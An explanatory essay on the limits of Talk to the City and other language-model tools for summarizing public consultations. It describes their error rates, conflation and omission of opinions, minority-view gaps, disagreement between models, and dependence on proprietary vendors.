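# Criticisms and limits of Talk to the City and of summarizing public opinion with language models

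## How Talk to the City turns responses into a report

Talk to the City is an open-source tool for summarizing public opinion. An organizer asks a group of people an open-ended question and uploads their responses. A large language model (a system trained on text to read and write language, such as OpenAI's GPT-4) sorts the responses into topics and restates them as short claims, and the tool presents the results as an interactive web page. The AI Objectives Institute, a non-profit research lab, develops it for unions, government agencies and other organizations whose leaders want to know what their members or citizens think.

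An opinion poll can reach thousands of people, but its questions are narrow and often leading. Focus groups and interviews bring out reasons and stories, but somebody has to read it all, which limits how many people can take part. In *How Can AI Be Used to Inform Policymaking?* (2024), Deger Turan and Colleen McKenzie, who both worked on Talk to the City, hope language models can ease this trade-off. A report on about 100 paragraph-long responses usually costs less than $10 in model fees, according to the AI Objectives Institute's *Process Card*, a specification sheet from May 2024.

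Earlier software solved part of the problem by avoiding free text. On Polis, a survey platform that Taiwan's government used in the mid-2010s to consult on ride-hailing, participants vote on short statements and the software maps who agrees with whom. Votes are structured data, so making a report from them is mostly counting. With free text, somebody has to decide what each person meant, and most of the doubts about Talk to the City arise because it leaves most of that work to the language model.

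### Origins and early versions

The idea for Talk to the City predates the software. In a remark that the Japanese writer nishio reproduces in *Talk to the City*, the researcher Anders Sandberg says the computer scientist Peter Eckersley came up with it when the two were discussing how to use AI to elicit preferences from large populations. The AI Objectives Institute dates the design work from February 2023. Its early project page, *Talk to the City*, lists Bruno Marnette as team lead, but he was not among the seven team members the institute listed by May 2024, who included Turan and McKenzie. Some of the money came from a $500,000 Future of Life Institute grant that also covered a second project, Moral Mirror, according to the funder's October notice, *AI Objectives Institute* (2023).

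On the early page, the institute called the tool a proof of concept. It hoped the first trials would show, among other things, whether language models were "already reliable enough to prove helpful" and how to mitigate safety and quality concerns. The trials used tweets, blog posts, Polis consultations and video interviews. One early report, readable in English or Mandarin, covered opinions on generative AI from a consultation that Audrey Tang, then Taiwan's digital minister, ran with the Collective Intelligence Project.

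Early versions grouped opinions with a statistical method that nishio identifies as BERTopic. BERTopic converts each piece of text into a long list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists, and then looks for clusters of similar lists. McKenzie, in *Scaling Deliberation @ Intelligent Cooperation Workshop*, also described a tool that combined clustering with chatbots. In this design, the language model first extracted people's arguments, which were then grouped into regions on a map of opinions that readers could explore.

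The order later flipped. The AI Objectives Institute's second version, Turbo, let users assemble the process from blocks on a screen. In the institute's *AI Pipeline Engineering Guide #1*, the block that extracts topics feeds into the block that extracts arguments. Turan and McKenzie use the same order in their four steps. The order changes what can happen to an unusual opinion.

### Four responses, four steps

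The institute's sample question is one a union might ask its members: "What should be our top priorities for improving workplace conditions?" Suppose four warehouse workers answer it. The workers, their responses and the model's output below are fictional. The responses go into the tool as a spreadsheet, with one response per row.

| id | participant | comment |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ana | The air on the night shift is awful. Half of us go home with headaches. |
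| 2 | Ben | Fix the ventilation in the packing hall. And post the schedule earlier, I can't book childcare with three days' notice. |
| 3 | Chidi | Schedules come out too late to plan anything. |
| 4 | Dana | Late schedules suit me, because people are still willing to swap. Whatever changes, keep the swaps. |

**Topics.** The model receives the full text of all the responses at once and returns a two-level list of headings, called topics and subtopics. Here it might produce "Scheduling", with the subtopics "Notice of shifts" and "Shift swaps", and "Physical environment", with the subtopic "Air quality". When Turan and McKenzie ran the tool on discussions about AI, most of the topics in the initial versions had "AI" in their titles. They got clearer headings by changing the model's written instructions, or prompt, to have it merge or rephrase particular topics. The organizer, as well as the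 model, may therefore have shaped the headings a reader sees.

**Claims.** The model then extracts claims from each response. A claim is a short statement of one opinion, in the model's words. The AI Objectives Institute's *tttc-turbo documentation* calls such claims "atomic". The model files each claim under a topic and subtopic from the list, together with the passage it came from. Ben's response yields two claims, one about ventilation and one about schedules. Ana's yields one, that the night shift needs better air, and the model leaves the headaches out of both the claim and the attached passage. Dana's yields the claim that workers should stay free to swap shifts. The model may or may not also record that late schedules suit Dana.

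Talk to the City now creates the headings before the claims, so an opinion that matches none of them has to go under a heading that fits badly or be left out. It avoided this risk when it grouped the arguments after collecting them.

**Duplicates.** The model next compares the claims within each topic and subtopic and merges those it classifies as equivalent, keeping all the original passages. Ben and Chidi both want earlier schedules, so their claims become one claim with two passages. Ana's and Ben's claims about air probably merge too, but it is less clear that they should. Ana complained about the night shift and Ben about the packing hall, and the spreadsheet doesn't show whether they meant the same room.

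**Sorting.** Finally, the tool ranks the topics by number of claims, draws charts and builds the page. Scheduling ranks first, with two claims to one.

| Topic | Subtopic | Claim | Quotes behind the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scheduling | Notice of shifts | Management should publish schedules earlier. | Ben: "post the schedule earlier, I can't book childcare with three days' notice"; Chidi: "Schedules come out too late to plan anything." |
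| Scheduling | Shift swaps | Workers should stay free to swap shifts. | Dana: "Whatever changes, keep the swaps." |
| Physical environment | Air quality | The workplace needs better ventilation. | Ana: "The air on the night shift is awful."; Ben: "Fix the ventilation in the packing hall." |

A reader who selects a claim sees the participant's own words in the last column. This connection, the quote link, is the designers' main safeguard. Turan and McKenzie argue that results are most transparent when they lead straight to the source material. With video interviews, the link can open a clip of the person speaking. Turbo's designers also wanted readers to be able to flag a claim as inaccurate, miscategorized or not belonging to the dataset, but only the last option worked when the institute wrote the documentation.

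The ranking measures how many distinct claims the model found under a topic, not how many people care about it, and talkative participants produce more claims. In one real project with twelve interviews, each person made between 30 and 79 claims, and two people supplied 155 of the 529. The AI Objectives Institute also includes the number of respondents per topic among the tool's outputs, so readers can distinguish the two measures.

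### What the organizer can change

Organizers can edit the prompt for each step that calls the language model. The institute found these settings most useful: the number of topics and subtopics, suggested themes for the main topics, the length of the quotations, and how aggressively the model merges duplicates. Two organizers with the same spreadsheet can therefore publish noticeably different reports.

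Suppose the union's organizer wants a one-page summary and tells the model to merge claims freely. The model might then fold Dana's claim into a broader one, "Workers want changes to scheduling", supported by quotes from Ben, Chidi and Dana. The quotes are all real, but Dana was content with late schedules and asked only to keep something that already exists. This error is conflation, which means merging two different opinions into one claim because they partly overlap. Hallucination is a different error, in which the output states something no participant said, such as a claim about pay in the union's report.

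Turan and McKenzie advise checking reports for conflation and worrying less about hallucination, which they did not find in their closest review. They attribute conflation to a direct trade-off between brevity and clarity. If the organizer allows only a few topics, the model has to group unlike things together. Allowing many topics preserves the distinctions but produces a report that few people will want to skim.

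### The tool in use, and the tool now

Turan and McKenzie document three deployments. The first, a collaboration with Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs, used the tool to analyze discussions from the AI Assembly, a series of five workshops held in 2023 on the future of AI. For Heal Michigan, the institute and the non-profit Silent Cry held video interviews with twelve people, ten of whom had served prison sentences, about their community's problems and possible solutions. The Mina Foundation, which governs a blockchain project, tried the tool on votes and comments about proposals for its governance.

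Speech goes through extra stages before it enters Talk to the City, so the tool may receive an edited version of what someone said. For Heal Michigan, the team transcribed the recordings, then cut the filler words and the interviewer's side of the conversation, according to *Using AI to Give People a Voice*, nishio's summary of the institute's case study. An answer such as "yes, that was the worst part" loses much of its meaning without the question. In Taiwan, the organizers used a GPT-4 model to summarize and classify what the speakers said before the opinions went into Talk to the City.

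All three deployments ran on GPT-4 and GPT-4-Turbo, models from 2023, and the software has changed since. The AI Objectives Institute's code repositories include the original report generator, a rewrite called tttc-light-js, and a WhatsApp agent that collects responses by chat. The rewrite's README, *Talk to the City*, describes a browser-based service that requires no installation. The rewrite still organizes claims into a tree of topics and subtopics, and a separate server now handles the language-model work.

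The institute does not name the model in that README. An older version remains in GainForest's *Talk to the City*, a copy of the code under another organization's account. In that version, users supply their own key, the password that gives a program access to a company's models. The setup calls for an OpenAI key, though the instructions also mention Anthropic's Claude. A report takes between 30 seconds and 15 minutes, depending on file size. The May 2024 specification sheet lists GPT-4 as the default and Claude among the tools. The name "Talk to the City" on a report therefore does not identify which model processed the responses.

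### Where meaning can be lost

A participant's opinion can be lost or distorted at four points. When the model extracts claims, it can misstate an opinion or leave it out, as when the fictional union report omits that late schedules suit Dana. When it groups and merges claims, it can put one under the wrong heading or combine two different opinions. The choice of model also matters, because Turan and McKenzie warn that training models to be less offensive may skew how they represent opinions that many people find immoral. Finally, opinions can be lost before the software runs, when somebody decides whom to ask. A fifth warehouse worker who never saw the question would be missing from the report even if the model summarized the other four accurately.

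## Errors in the extracted claims, and what links to quotes can catch

The designers checked the model's claims most thoroughly in Heal Michigan, the project built on video interviews with twelve people. GPT-4 extracted 529 claims from about eight hours of video. Because the tool was new and the interviewees belonged to a marginalized community, the team asked each of them to review the claims from their own interview. They could flag a claim as inaccurate, as misfiled (correct, but under the wrong topic) or for removal. They flagged 26 claims, or 4.91%. Turan and McKenzie give the results person by person:

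| Interviewee | Claims | Removed | Inaccurate | Misfiled | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 37 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 13.5% |
| 7 | 79 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 10.1% |
| 4 | 34 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 8.8% |
| 1 | 76 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 7.9% |
| 6 | 40 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 7.5% |
| 5 | 38 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2.6% |
| The other six together | 225 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| All twelve | 529 | 15 | 7 | 4 | 4.9% |

Turan and McKenzie round this to a 5% error rate and say the accuracy exceeded their expectations. But the figure combines different kinds of faults. Removals make up more than half of the total and include duplicates and other requests to take something out, so some of the removed claims may have been accurate. Interviewee 3, who has the highest rate in the table, called no claims inaccurate. If we count only the claims that misstated what somebody said, the error rate is 7 in 529, or 1.3%.

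The average combines six people who flagged nothing with six who flagged 26 of their 304 claims, or 8.6%. The model may have handled some interviews better than others, or some people may have read their claims more carefully. With only one reviewer per claim, it is impossible to tell.

After the review, the team corrected the 11 inaccurate and misfiled claims and dropped the other 15. The designers also report a "revised error rate" of 2.84%, which counts only the 15 dropped claims. The name is confusing because those claims are no longer in the report.

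Other reports had more claims that repeated another claim or sat under the wrong topic. The AI Objectives Institute estimated in its specification sheet that these made up to 10% of the claims in its reports so far, which made some reports misleading. The institute also noted that in Heal Michigan, GPT-4 had used words such as "convict", which went against the community's norms. None of the three flags covers claims that are accurate in substance but attribute to someone a word they would never use.

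### Conflation and extrapolation

Turan and McKenzie found no hallucinations in their Heal Michigan review. Their example of conflation comes from the Taiwanese workshops, where participants discussed automating medical care. One speaker wondered whether smart wheelchairs would "reduce the number of times patients come to the hospital". Another asked whether technology would "reduce the number of people accompanying patients to the hospital". In one version of the report, the model combined these into one claim: "Technological advancements may reduce the number of times caregivers visit the hospital."

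The two speakers were asking about different things. Fewer trips to the hospital could be a relief for patients, whereas fewer companions could leave them alone there. The claim omits the first speaker's point and turns two questions into a tentative prediction.

Even without hallucinations, a model can attribute a real opinion to the wrong person. In *Inductive Claims Extraction at Scale*, Chausson and Ross (2026) tested a similar process on tweets about the 2020 US presidential election and the 2022 World Cup. They gave Claude Sonnet 5, a much newer model than GPT-4, batches of 30 tweets and asked for the main claims, with a list of the tweets that made each one. Every claim was correct for at least one tweet in its batch, but about one in eight of the pairings between a tweet and a claim was wrong.

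In most of these errors, the model extrapolated from what the author wrote to something the author may have assumed. For example, it extracted "FIFA is corrupt" from a tweet that only blamed FIFA for "enabling situations like this". It also took some sarcasm literally and sometimes treated a quotation as the tweeter's own view.

Participants may not catch this kind of error. An interviewee might let an extrapolated claim pass because she agrees with it, even though she never said it. That could be one reason the Michigan interviewees called so few claims inaccurate. Another possible reason is that their interviews averaged 40 minutes, which gave the model far more context than a tweet would.

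### What the Michigan review did not measure

The interviewees judged claims that the model had produced, so their judgments measure precision (the share of extracted claims that are correct) but not recall (the share of the opinions expressed that the model extracted).

In the fictional warehouse, the four workers express six opinions: one from Ana, two from Ben, one from Chidi and two from Dana. The model extracts five of them correctly but misses Dana's opinion that late schedules suit her. Precision is 100%, but recall is 83%. If the union asked Dana to check the claim about shift swaps, she would approve it.

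Something similar happened in Michigan. One interviewee couldn't find housing after her release from prison, so she moved into an abandoned house, where she felt safer than on the streets. She fixed it up over the years until the owner signed it over to her. Turan and McKenzie write that her story was missing from the quotes about access to housing in every version of the report. The report made the general point that "there needs to be better access to housing" without one of the most telling stories behind it. They conclude that language models are better at finding broad themes than at picking out specific, interesting details.

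The designers could notice the gap because they had the interviews, but nothing in the report would show a reader that a story was missing.

To measure recall, somebody has to read the original text and list the claims in it. Chausson and Ross did this for 720 tweets. One of them wrote down every claim they could find, and a second person checked part of the list and agreed with nearly all of it. Chausson and Ross then compared the list with the model's output.

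| Measure | Election tweets | World Cup tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 88% | 87% |
| Recall, including partial matches | 56% | 63% |
| Recall, exact matches only | 29% | 23% |

A partial match might pair the claim that Saudi Arabia's win over Argentina was unexpected with the claim that it was among the greatest upsets in the tournament's history. Whether that counts as recovering the opinion depends on how much the difference matters to the reader. Even if partial matches count, the model missed 44% of the election claims and 37% of the World Cup claims.

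These percentages don't apply directly to Talk to the City. The researchers asked the model for the "main claims" in each batch, while the human reader listed everything, so some of the misses may be points that the model treated as minor. Talk to the City extracts claims from each response in turn, so it should be less likely to miss small points. Recall also seems to depend on what else is in the batch. When Chausson and Ross mixed tweets from different topics and communities, recall fell to 48% for the election and 51% for the World Cup.

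Still, the test is a reason not to infer good recall from good precision. It also affects how to read the numbers in a report. Chausson and Ross would use their method to find out which claims exist, and possibly to rank them, but not to measure exactly how common each one is.

### What a quote link can catch

How much protection a quote link offers depends on the fault. Suppose the union's report contains the following four errors.

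| Fault | In the union's report | What a reader finds by clicking |
|---|---|---|
| Invented claim | "Workers want higher pay." | No quote, or a quote about something else |
| Altered meaning | "Workers want changes to scheduling", with Dana among the supporters | Dana's words, which may reveal that she disagrees |
| Misfiling | Chidi's complaint about schedules, under "Physical environment" | A genuine quote under the wrong heading |
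| Omission | Nothing about late schedules suiting Dana | Nothing, because there is no claim to click |

The invented claim about pay is the easiest error to catch, because nobody mentioned pay and the model has no suitable passage to attach. Anyone who opens the topic where Chidi's complaint was misfiled will notice the mistake, but a union official who looks only under "Scheduling" won't see the complaint and has no reason to search for it elsewhere.

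Altered meaning is harder to catch, because a genuine quote can seem to support a false claim. If the link leads only to "Whatever changes, keep the swaps", a reader may think that Dana accepts the changes. The link exposes the mistake only if the quote includes her previous sentence, in which she says that late schedules suit her.

In a real report, quotes can be too short to check claims against. Turan and McKenzie write that in the Mina Foundation's trial, the quoted text was "often insufficient to represent the specific reasoning behind individual claims". The members were weighing complex technical and economic questions, and a short excerpt could show what they thought but not why. Organizers can ask for longer quotes, but that gives readers more to read.

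The quote also has to be exact. In the process that Turan and McKenzie describe, the language model supplies both the claim and the quote supporting it, and none of the four steps checks the quote against the original response. Ordinary software could catch quotes that the model has reworded to fit a claim, by searching the response for the exact words and rejecting any quote that doesn't match.

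Even an exact match proves only that the quoted words were in the file the organizer uploaded. In Taiwan, a GPT-4 model had already summarized the discussions, so a quote could match the file but not what the speaker said. The Michigan clips let viewers hear the speaker's tone, which helps them recognize sarcasm, but according to nishio, the team had cut the interviewer's questions from the clips too.

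Some quotes are hard to judge without background knowledge. The Michigan interviewees talked about "good time credits", which shorten a prison sentence for good behavior, and the report didn't explain the term. Policy jargon can cause the same problem. *Where are the good policy ideas?*, by the AI company Imbue, analyzes more than 1,450 submissions to a 2023 US government consultation on AI accountability. Twenty corporations, including Imbue, used the exact phrase "risk-based", and only Imbue opposed that approach. Imbue argues that risk-based regulation favors companies by relying on impact assessments and internal controls at the expense of legal liability. If a summary said all twenty supported "regulation", a reader who didn't know what "risk-based" meant could open an accurate quote and see nothing wrong.

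The links help only if people click them. Few will open the quotes behind 529 claims, and those who check only the surprising ones will miss errors that look reasonable. For example, the Taiwanese claim about caregivers seems plausible until one reads the two questions behind it.

### Asking the participants

Participants can best judge whether a claim misrepresents them. Turan and McKenzie recommend asking them to confirm the summaries of their views, both to catch errors and to add legitimacy. This was manageable with twelve people, but it would have been much harder in the Taiwanese workshops, where more than 400 participants produced over 2,000 opinions, which the organizers anonymized.

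An organizer could also use the review to catch omissions by showing people their full response alongside their claims and asking what is missing, which the woman with the abandoned house could have answered in a sentence.

### Comparing the output with human readings

The designers also suggest having participants write a quick analysis of their own and compare it with the model's. This can expose omissions, since participants may remember a point that the model left out. The model's analysis may also include something that the participants overlooked, so a difference doesn't prove that the model is wrong.

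A careful comparison takes a lot of work. Imbue's *Methodology for analyzing the individual comments to the NTIA's AI RFC* covers about 1,200 comments from individuals in the same US consultation. Imbue first asked language models for summaries, but abandoned the idea. It said the summaries "often hid important content" and did not accurately reflect people's concerns. It switched to 15 yes-or-no questions, such as whether the commenter expressed concern about loss of privacy. Imbue compared the models' answers with its own on 18 submissions, and recruited 406 people online to answer the same questions about a larger set.

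On the 18 submissions, GPT-4 agreed with Imbue's answers slightly more often than the recruits did, though the difference may be due to chance. Both erred mainly by seeing concerns the author had not expressed. Asking the models (GPT-4 and Claude 2, both from 2023) to reason before answering tended to make this worse, because they sometimes cited evidence that wasn't in the submission. Imbue spent around $4,000 on the human answers and a similar amount on model fees, far more than a typical Talk to the City report costs.

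Answers to yes-or-no questions are easier to check than summaries, but they cover only the concerns that somebody thought to ask about. Talk to the City's designers intend it for discussions in which the most important topics are unclear and leaders want to avoid imposing their own framing. Adopting Imbue's method would therefore make an organizer's results more reliable but remove much of the reason for using the tool.

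A good result in one project also doesn't remove the need to check the next. Imbue's *The need for trust* warns that an evaluation shows only how a model performs on a particular dataset. The Michigan review used long interviews with people who cared a great deal about the result, so a union with 2,000 two-line survey responses would need its own test.

Human readers also miss things. Raso (2025), in *AI-Generated Regulation*, argues that AI summaries of public comments will probably make US agency staff less likely to overlook important ones. This is a fair point about officials who face thousands of comments on a deadline, but it is less reassuring if they read the summary instead of the comments. Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) plans to use its Consult tool on major consultations without officials reviewing every response. Officials will still check the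 themes and how the tool sorts responses into them, according to DSIT's *Government-built Humphrey AI tool reviews responses to consultation for first time*. But if they work from the themes, they may never notice a theme the model missed.

### Copying instead of rewriting

A stricter safeguard is to let the software select people's words but not change them. Lequeu, Labat and colleagues tried this in *The GDN-CC Dataset* (2026), as the first step in processing contributions to the Grand Débat National, a nationwide consultation that the French government held in 2019. Five graduate students in political science read 1,231 contributions and marked each passage that expressed a distinct point. The researchers then trained several models to do the same.

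A small model that labels each word as inside or outside a passage did best, ahead of GPT-4.1. Because it only labels existing text, it cannot make up a quote.

The passages were often hard to understand on their own, so the French process then rewrites them. The researchers also wanted to put everyone's points in the same clear style, because people's writing skills vary with their social background. Rewriting made it easier for software to group similar opinions, but it also brought back the errors that copying avoids. When Lequeu and colleagues examined 100 rewritten passages that the annotators had needed to correct, 72% of the errors were analysis or conclusions that the model had added, despite instructions not to. Often, the annotators only had to delete the additions.

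The researchers found added analysis in 19% of GPT-4.1's rewrites, but in only 2% of those from a small model they had trained on the corrected examples. The small model's most common fault was misunderstanding the passage, usually by oversimplifying it, which happened in 12% of cases. It was more likely to leave something out than to add something.

A tool could group opinions by their rewritten versions and show readers only the original wording. Someone would still have to decide which words to copy. The French annotators usually agreed on roughly where a point was, but fewer than half of the passages they marked had exactly the same beginning and end.

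## Which views the summaries show, and how far that depends on the model

A report can quote everyone correctly and still give a skewed picture of what they think. Turan and McKenzie suggest that the way companies train language models may be one cause. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's answers, and the training makes the model more likely to give answers like those they prefer. If the raters mark down offensive answers, the model becomes more polite. But a tool for reporting opinions has to convey what people said even when most readers would find it immoral, and Turan and McKenzie warn that this training may make that harder.

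Suppose one of the warehouse workers had also written, "Stop giving the good shifts to foreigners." A model that favors polite wording might turn this into "Management should allocate shifts more fairly." The union would miss the hostility and might count the writer among colleagues who only want a better rota. Turan and McKenzie don't measure how often this happens. Models can also make the tone harsher, as when GPT-4 used the word "convict" in Michigan.

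Inoffensive opinions can be left out too, because a short report can cover only a limited number of topics. In Taiwan, the designers allowed up to ten subtopics per topic, and the model used all ten. Two of them, "Workshop and Discussion" and "Workshop Experience", have similar names, but one covered the effects the workshops might have and the other covered how it felt to take part. The designers kept the long lists because their readers didn't need a brief summary. They could have set a lower limit, at the risk of more conflations like the one about hospital visits, or published a separate report for each workshop.

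The long list also had the benefit of including topics such as "Society and Culture", which had come up in several workshops although none was officially about it. Turan and McKenzie expect that a human analyst would have relied more on the official topics. That seems plausible, but they had no human-written report to compare with the model's.

### Minority views

*Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) tests whether summaries favor common opinions, using a dataset called DeliberationBank. The researchers asked ten questions, on subjects from tipping to vaccination, and collected written opinions from 300 Americans on each, 3,000 in all. Five language models summarized batches of these opinions. Another 4,500 people then wrote their own opinion on one of the questions and rated a summary from 1 to 5 on how well it represented their view. They also rated how informative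 and neutral it was, and said whether they would approve of policymakers using it.

The researchers then tested 18 models, which produced nearly 700,000 pairs of an opinion and a summary. These were far too many for people to rate, so they trained a small model on the human ratings to act as a judge. It takes a question, one opinion and one summary, and scores each quality from 0 to 1. A human rating of 1 corresponds to 0.25 on this scale and a rating of 5 to 0.75, because the researchers needed the ends of the scale for a second task, in which people compared two summaries. A difference of 0.08 on the judge's scale therefore equals about 0.6 of a point on the five-point human scale.

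To find minority views, the researchers collected 1,000 new opinions on the Trump administration's tariffs and another 1,000 on how AI had changed people's lives. They asked the writers whether their opinion differed from that of most Americans. Since people can be wrong about this, the researchers also used software to pick out roughly the 10% of opinions whose wording differed most from that of similar responses. One of these opinions was that tariffs help restart conversations about race. Another came from someone who used AI to ferment kombucha.

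| Group compared with everyone else | Lower score on tariffs | Lower score on AI |
|---|---|---|
| People who thought their view was unusual | up to 0.08 | about 0.02 |
| People whose text was unusual | 0.03 | 0.04 |

When the researchers randomly picked as many people as were in the group with unusual text, the difference was only 0.001 to 0.002. The size of the group with unusual text therefore doesn't explain its lower scores.

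The two definitions of a minority covered mostly different people. Those who thought their view was unusual often wrote hesitantly, with phrases such as "I'm not sure". The researchers suggest this makes their opinions easier to overlook. Some of the gap on tariffs may therefore reflect vague writing, and an organizer could reduce it by asking follow-up questions.

Choosing a different model would do little to help people with unusual opinions. Across all ten questions, the gap for unusual text was between 0.031 and 0.040 for every model. The models' average scores across the four qualities were also close, from 0.550 to 0.622.

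Some gap is unavoidable, since a summary of 1,000 opinions can't give each one a sentence. The judge is also imperfect. Its scores have a correlation of about 0.48 with people's ratings, where 1 means perfect agreement on the ranking and 0 means no relationship. When the researchers used the best general-purpose model as a judge, the correlation was only about 0.20. Averaging over many opinions evens out the judge's random errors, but a tendency to misread unusual text could produce a gap by itself.

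The study also tested 2025 models writing prose summaries, whereas Talk to the City lists claims with quotes. An opinion held by one person can keep its own entry there if the model extracts it and doesn't merge it into another claim. The researchers screened out extreme questions, so their results provide little evidence about the designers' worry over offensive opinions.

In the current version of the study, the researchers tested whether the order of the comments biased the summaries and found no effect. They gave two models lists of 500 and 1,000 comments, and the summaries represented comments near the top no better or worse than those near the bottom. In an early abstract, the researchers had warned that order could bias a summary, and the introduction still lists "order bias" among the findings.

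*Realizing the Potential Gains of AI-Enabled Deliberative Democracy* (Weinberg, 2026) names Talk to the City among the tools that can preserve minority views, but later warns that automated summaries tend to lose uncommon opinions. In its hypothetical example, 200 of 10,000 comments on a transit plan concern one immigrant neighborhood, and the summary puts them under "community impact". Weinberg wants independent tests of whether such tools protect rare opinions about as well as human analysts do, and would bar any tool that fails from public consultations. The Michigan review didn't measure recall, so it couldn't have tested this.

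Some people soften others' opinions on purpose. In *Conversation with Vehbi Deger Turan, Isabel Hou, Jia-Wei Cui*, a meeting transcript from Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs, Audrey Tang tells Turan that building bridges between groups always involves "some misrepresentation". A speaker may barely accept a paraphrase that helps the other side understand them. Tang was describing a planned AI facilitator that would help people move toward each other in small steps. The same softening would be a fault in a report meant to record where people stood before any compromise.

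### Deciding what the group thinks before writing it down

When a language model summarizes conflicting opinions in a single step, it decides what the group thinks while writing the summary. In *Faithful Summarisation under Disagreement via Belief-Level Aggregation*, Aghaebe, Apekey and colleagues (2026) separated these tasks and tested the method on film reviews. A language model first notes what each critic thought of up to seven aspects of the film, such as plot and pacing. The method then uses a formula to find the overall verdict that disagrees as little as possible with the critics taken together. Finally, a language model puts that verdict into words.

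The formula needs a rule for combining disagreements, and how much a minority affects the result depends on that rule. Suppose 60 warehouse workers want earlier schedules and 40 oppose them. If "for" counts as 1, "mixed" as 0 and "against" as −1, each worker's disagreement with a possible verdict is the distance between their scores.

| Verdict on earlier schedules | Total distance from all workers | Largest distance from any worker |
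|---|---|---|
| For | 80 | 2 |
| Mixed | 100 | 1 |
| Against | 120 | 2 |

If the rule is to minimize the total distance, the verdict is "for", which doesn't reflect the 40 opponents. If the rule is to minimize the largest distance, the verdict is "mixed", and it would be the same with a single opponent. A formula lets everyone see which rule the organizer chose, but it doesn't make that choice neutral.

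Aghaebe and colleagues had GPT-4.1 grade the summaries out of 10 and checked the summaries for 50 films themselves. The smallest model, a version of Meta's Llama, scored 1.2 for showing disagreement when it combined the reviews directly and 6.4 when it worked from the formula's result. GPT-5's score fell from 6.7 to 5.1. The method brought weak models close to strong ones but did not improve on the best. A much larger model had already extracted the opinions from the reviews, which also helped the small models.

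The method would be harder to use in a public consultation because somebody would have to choose the aspects in advance, as Imbue did with its yes-or-no questions. Positive or negative scores also leave out people's reasons. The method might record that late schedules suit Dana, but not her reason, which is that they keep her colleagues willing to swap. It would work better as an addition to claims and quotes, for a few disputes that the organizer already knows about.

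### Four models, one set of comments

Models that are equally good at telling supporters from opponents can still organize the commenters' arguments very differently. In *When Models Disagree*, Najera, Moon and colleagues (2026) gave four models 1,260 public comments on a US rule about which foods stores must stock to accept federal food benefits. For each comment, the models (Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4, Llama 3.3 and Mistral Medium) had to identify whether the writer supported the rule and label the main argument in one or two words.

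The researchers labeled a sample of 150 comments themselves, and the models correctly identified support or opposition 93% to 96% of the time, but the models' themes rarely matched. The researchers then repeated the exercise with a list of 17 categories that experts had drawn up for an earlier study of the same comments.

| Result for each comment | Models choose the themes | Experts' categories |
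|---|---|---|
| All four models agree on the theme | 1.4% | 29.9% |
| Two different themes | 13.9% | 49.0% |
| Three or four different themes | 78.3% | 12.4% |
| Models disagree on support or opposition | 6.3% | 8.7% |

The 1.4% figure overstates the disagreement. One convenience-store worker objected to keeping a set number of units on display because perishable food would spoil. GPT-5.4 labeled this "small store burden", Gemini chose "Inventory waste", and the other two chose "small business impact". All of these are reasonable, but a short label has room for only one. Still, an official who reads that people are worried about waste may look for a different solution from one who reads that they are worried about small businesses.

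The experts' list reduced the disagreement partly by leaving fewer labels to choose from. With that list, Gemini picked the same category as the researchers for 70% of the sample, and Mistral for only 41%. Mistral had been the most accurate on support and opposition when the models chose their own themes, so an organizer who picked it for that accuracy would have had the worst model for sorting arguments.

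Changing the model altered the themes more than rewording the prompt did. To compare two lists of themes, Najera and colleagues divided the number of labels the lists shared by the number of distinct labels across both. The result averaged 0.13 for the same model with different prompts and 0.03 for different models. This measure counts "food access" and "access to food" as different themes, so some of the gap reflects differences in wording, but the researchers found a similar pattern when they grouped labels by meaning in a smaller sample.

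Human readings also change, so they aren't a fixed standard. In that sample of 40 comments, a human reader changed 21 labels after seeing what the models had written, more than any of the models changed. Nine of the new labels expressed an idea that was in none of the models' initial readings. Najera and colleagues therefore recommend keeping every model's reading and having a person review the comments on which the models differ.

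Talk to the City can extract several claims from one response, so it doesn't have to reduce the response to a single main argument. But one model writes the list of topics, and every claim has to fit under one of them. At little extra cost, an organizer could run the same spreadsheet through a second model and look closely at any topic that appears in only one report.

### Is a model an objective outsider?

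These differences weaken an argument that Turan and McKenzie make for using a language model at the Mina Foundation, whose members wanted to govern themselves without a hierarchy. If a few members analyzed everyone's comments, they would gain influence over the results and learn more than the others about what members thought. Turan and McKenzie call a language model a "relatively objective and uninvolved alternative" because it cannot benefit from the outcome, though they add that it isn't an objective frame of reference.

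A model can have a slant even though it won't favor a proposal in the hope of profiting from it. For *Opportunities and Risks of LLMs for Scalable Deliberation with Polis* (2023), Small, Vendrov and colleagues had an early version of Claude vote on comments from a consultation in Bowling Green, Kentucky. The residents' votes had formed two groups, and Claude voted more like the more socially progressive group. They warn that political bias may affect what a model extracts and emphasizes. However, they measured Claude's votes rather than its summaries, and a model that leans one way on a question might still summarize both sides fairly.

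Even if a model has no stake in a discussion, the company that made it may have one. Talk to the City has processed discussions of AI governance with models from OpenAI, which such governance would affect. There is no evidence that OpenAI influenced a report, but a suspicious participant can't rule it out by reading Talk to the City's code. The person who edits the prompts also regains some of the influence over the report that using a model was supposed to remove.

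### Relying on a company's model

All three deployments that Turan and McKenzie describe used proprietary models. Anyone can read Talk to the City's code and default prompts, but outsiders cannot inspect the GPT-4 models that interpreted the responses, because OpenAI doesn't publish their weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves.

This makes reports harder to compare over time. Najera and colleagues caution that their results may change as companies update the models. If the union repeats its survey next year and "Scheduling" ranks lower, the workers may have changed their minds or the model may be sorting their answers differently. The union could check by running last year's responses through the new model, or this year's through the old one if the company still offers it.

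The responses also leave the organizer's control, because the first step sends their full text to the model. A union's responses could include complaints about an employer who would like to know who made them. Removing names helps, but a remark about childcare and the packing hall may still identify Ben.

Weinberg is concerned about who controls the infrastructure. A vendor can discontinue a product or change its behavior without asking the public bodies that depend on it, and few of those bodies have the staff to audit what they buy. Weinberg compares this to privatizing electoral infrastructure. Talk to the City's open code gives its users some protection, since a developer could connect it to another company's model. However, the new model would need testing, because the AI Objectives Institute chose the default prompts based on how well they had worked on earlier datasets.

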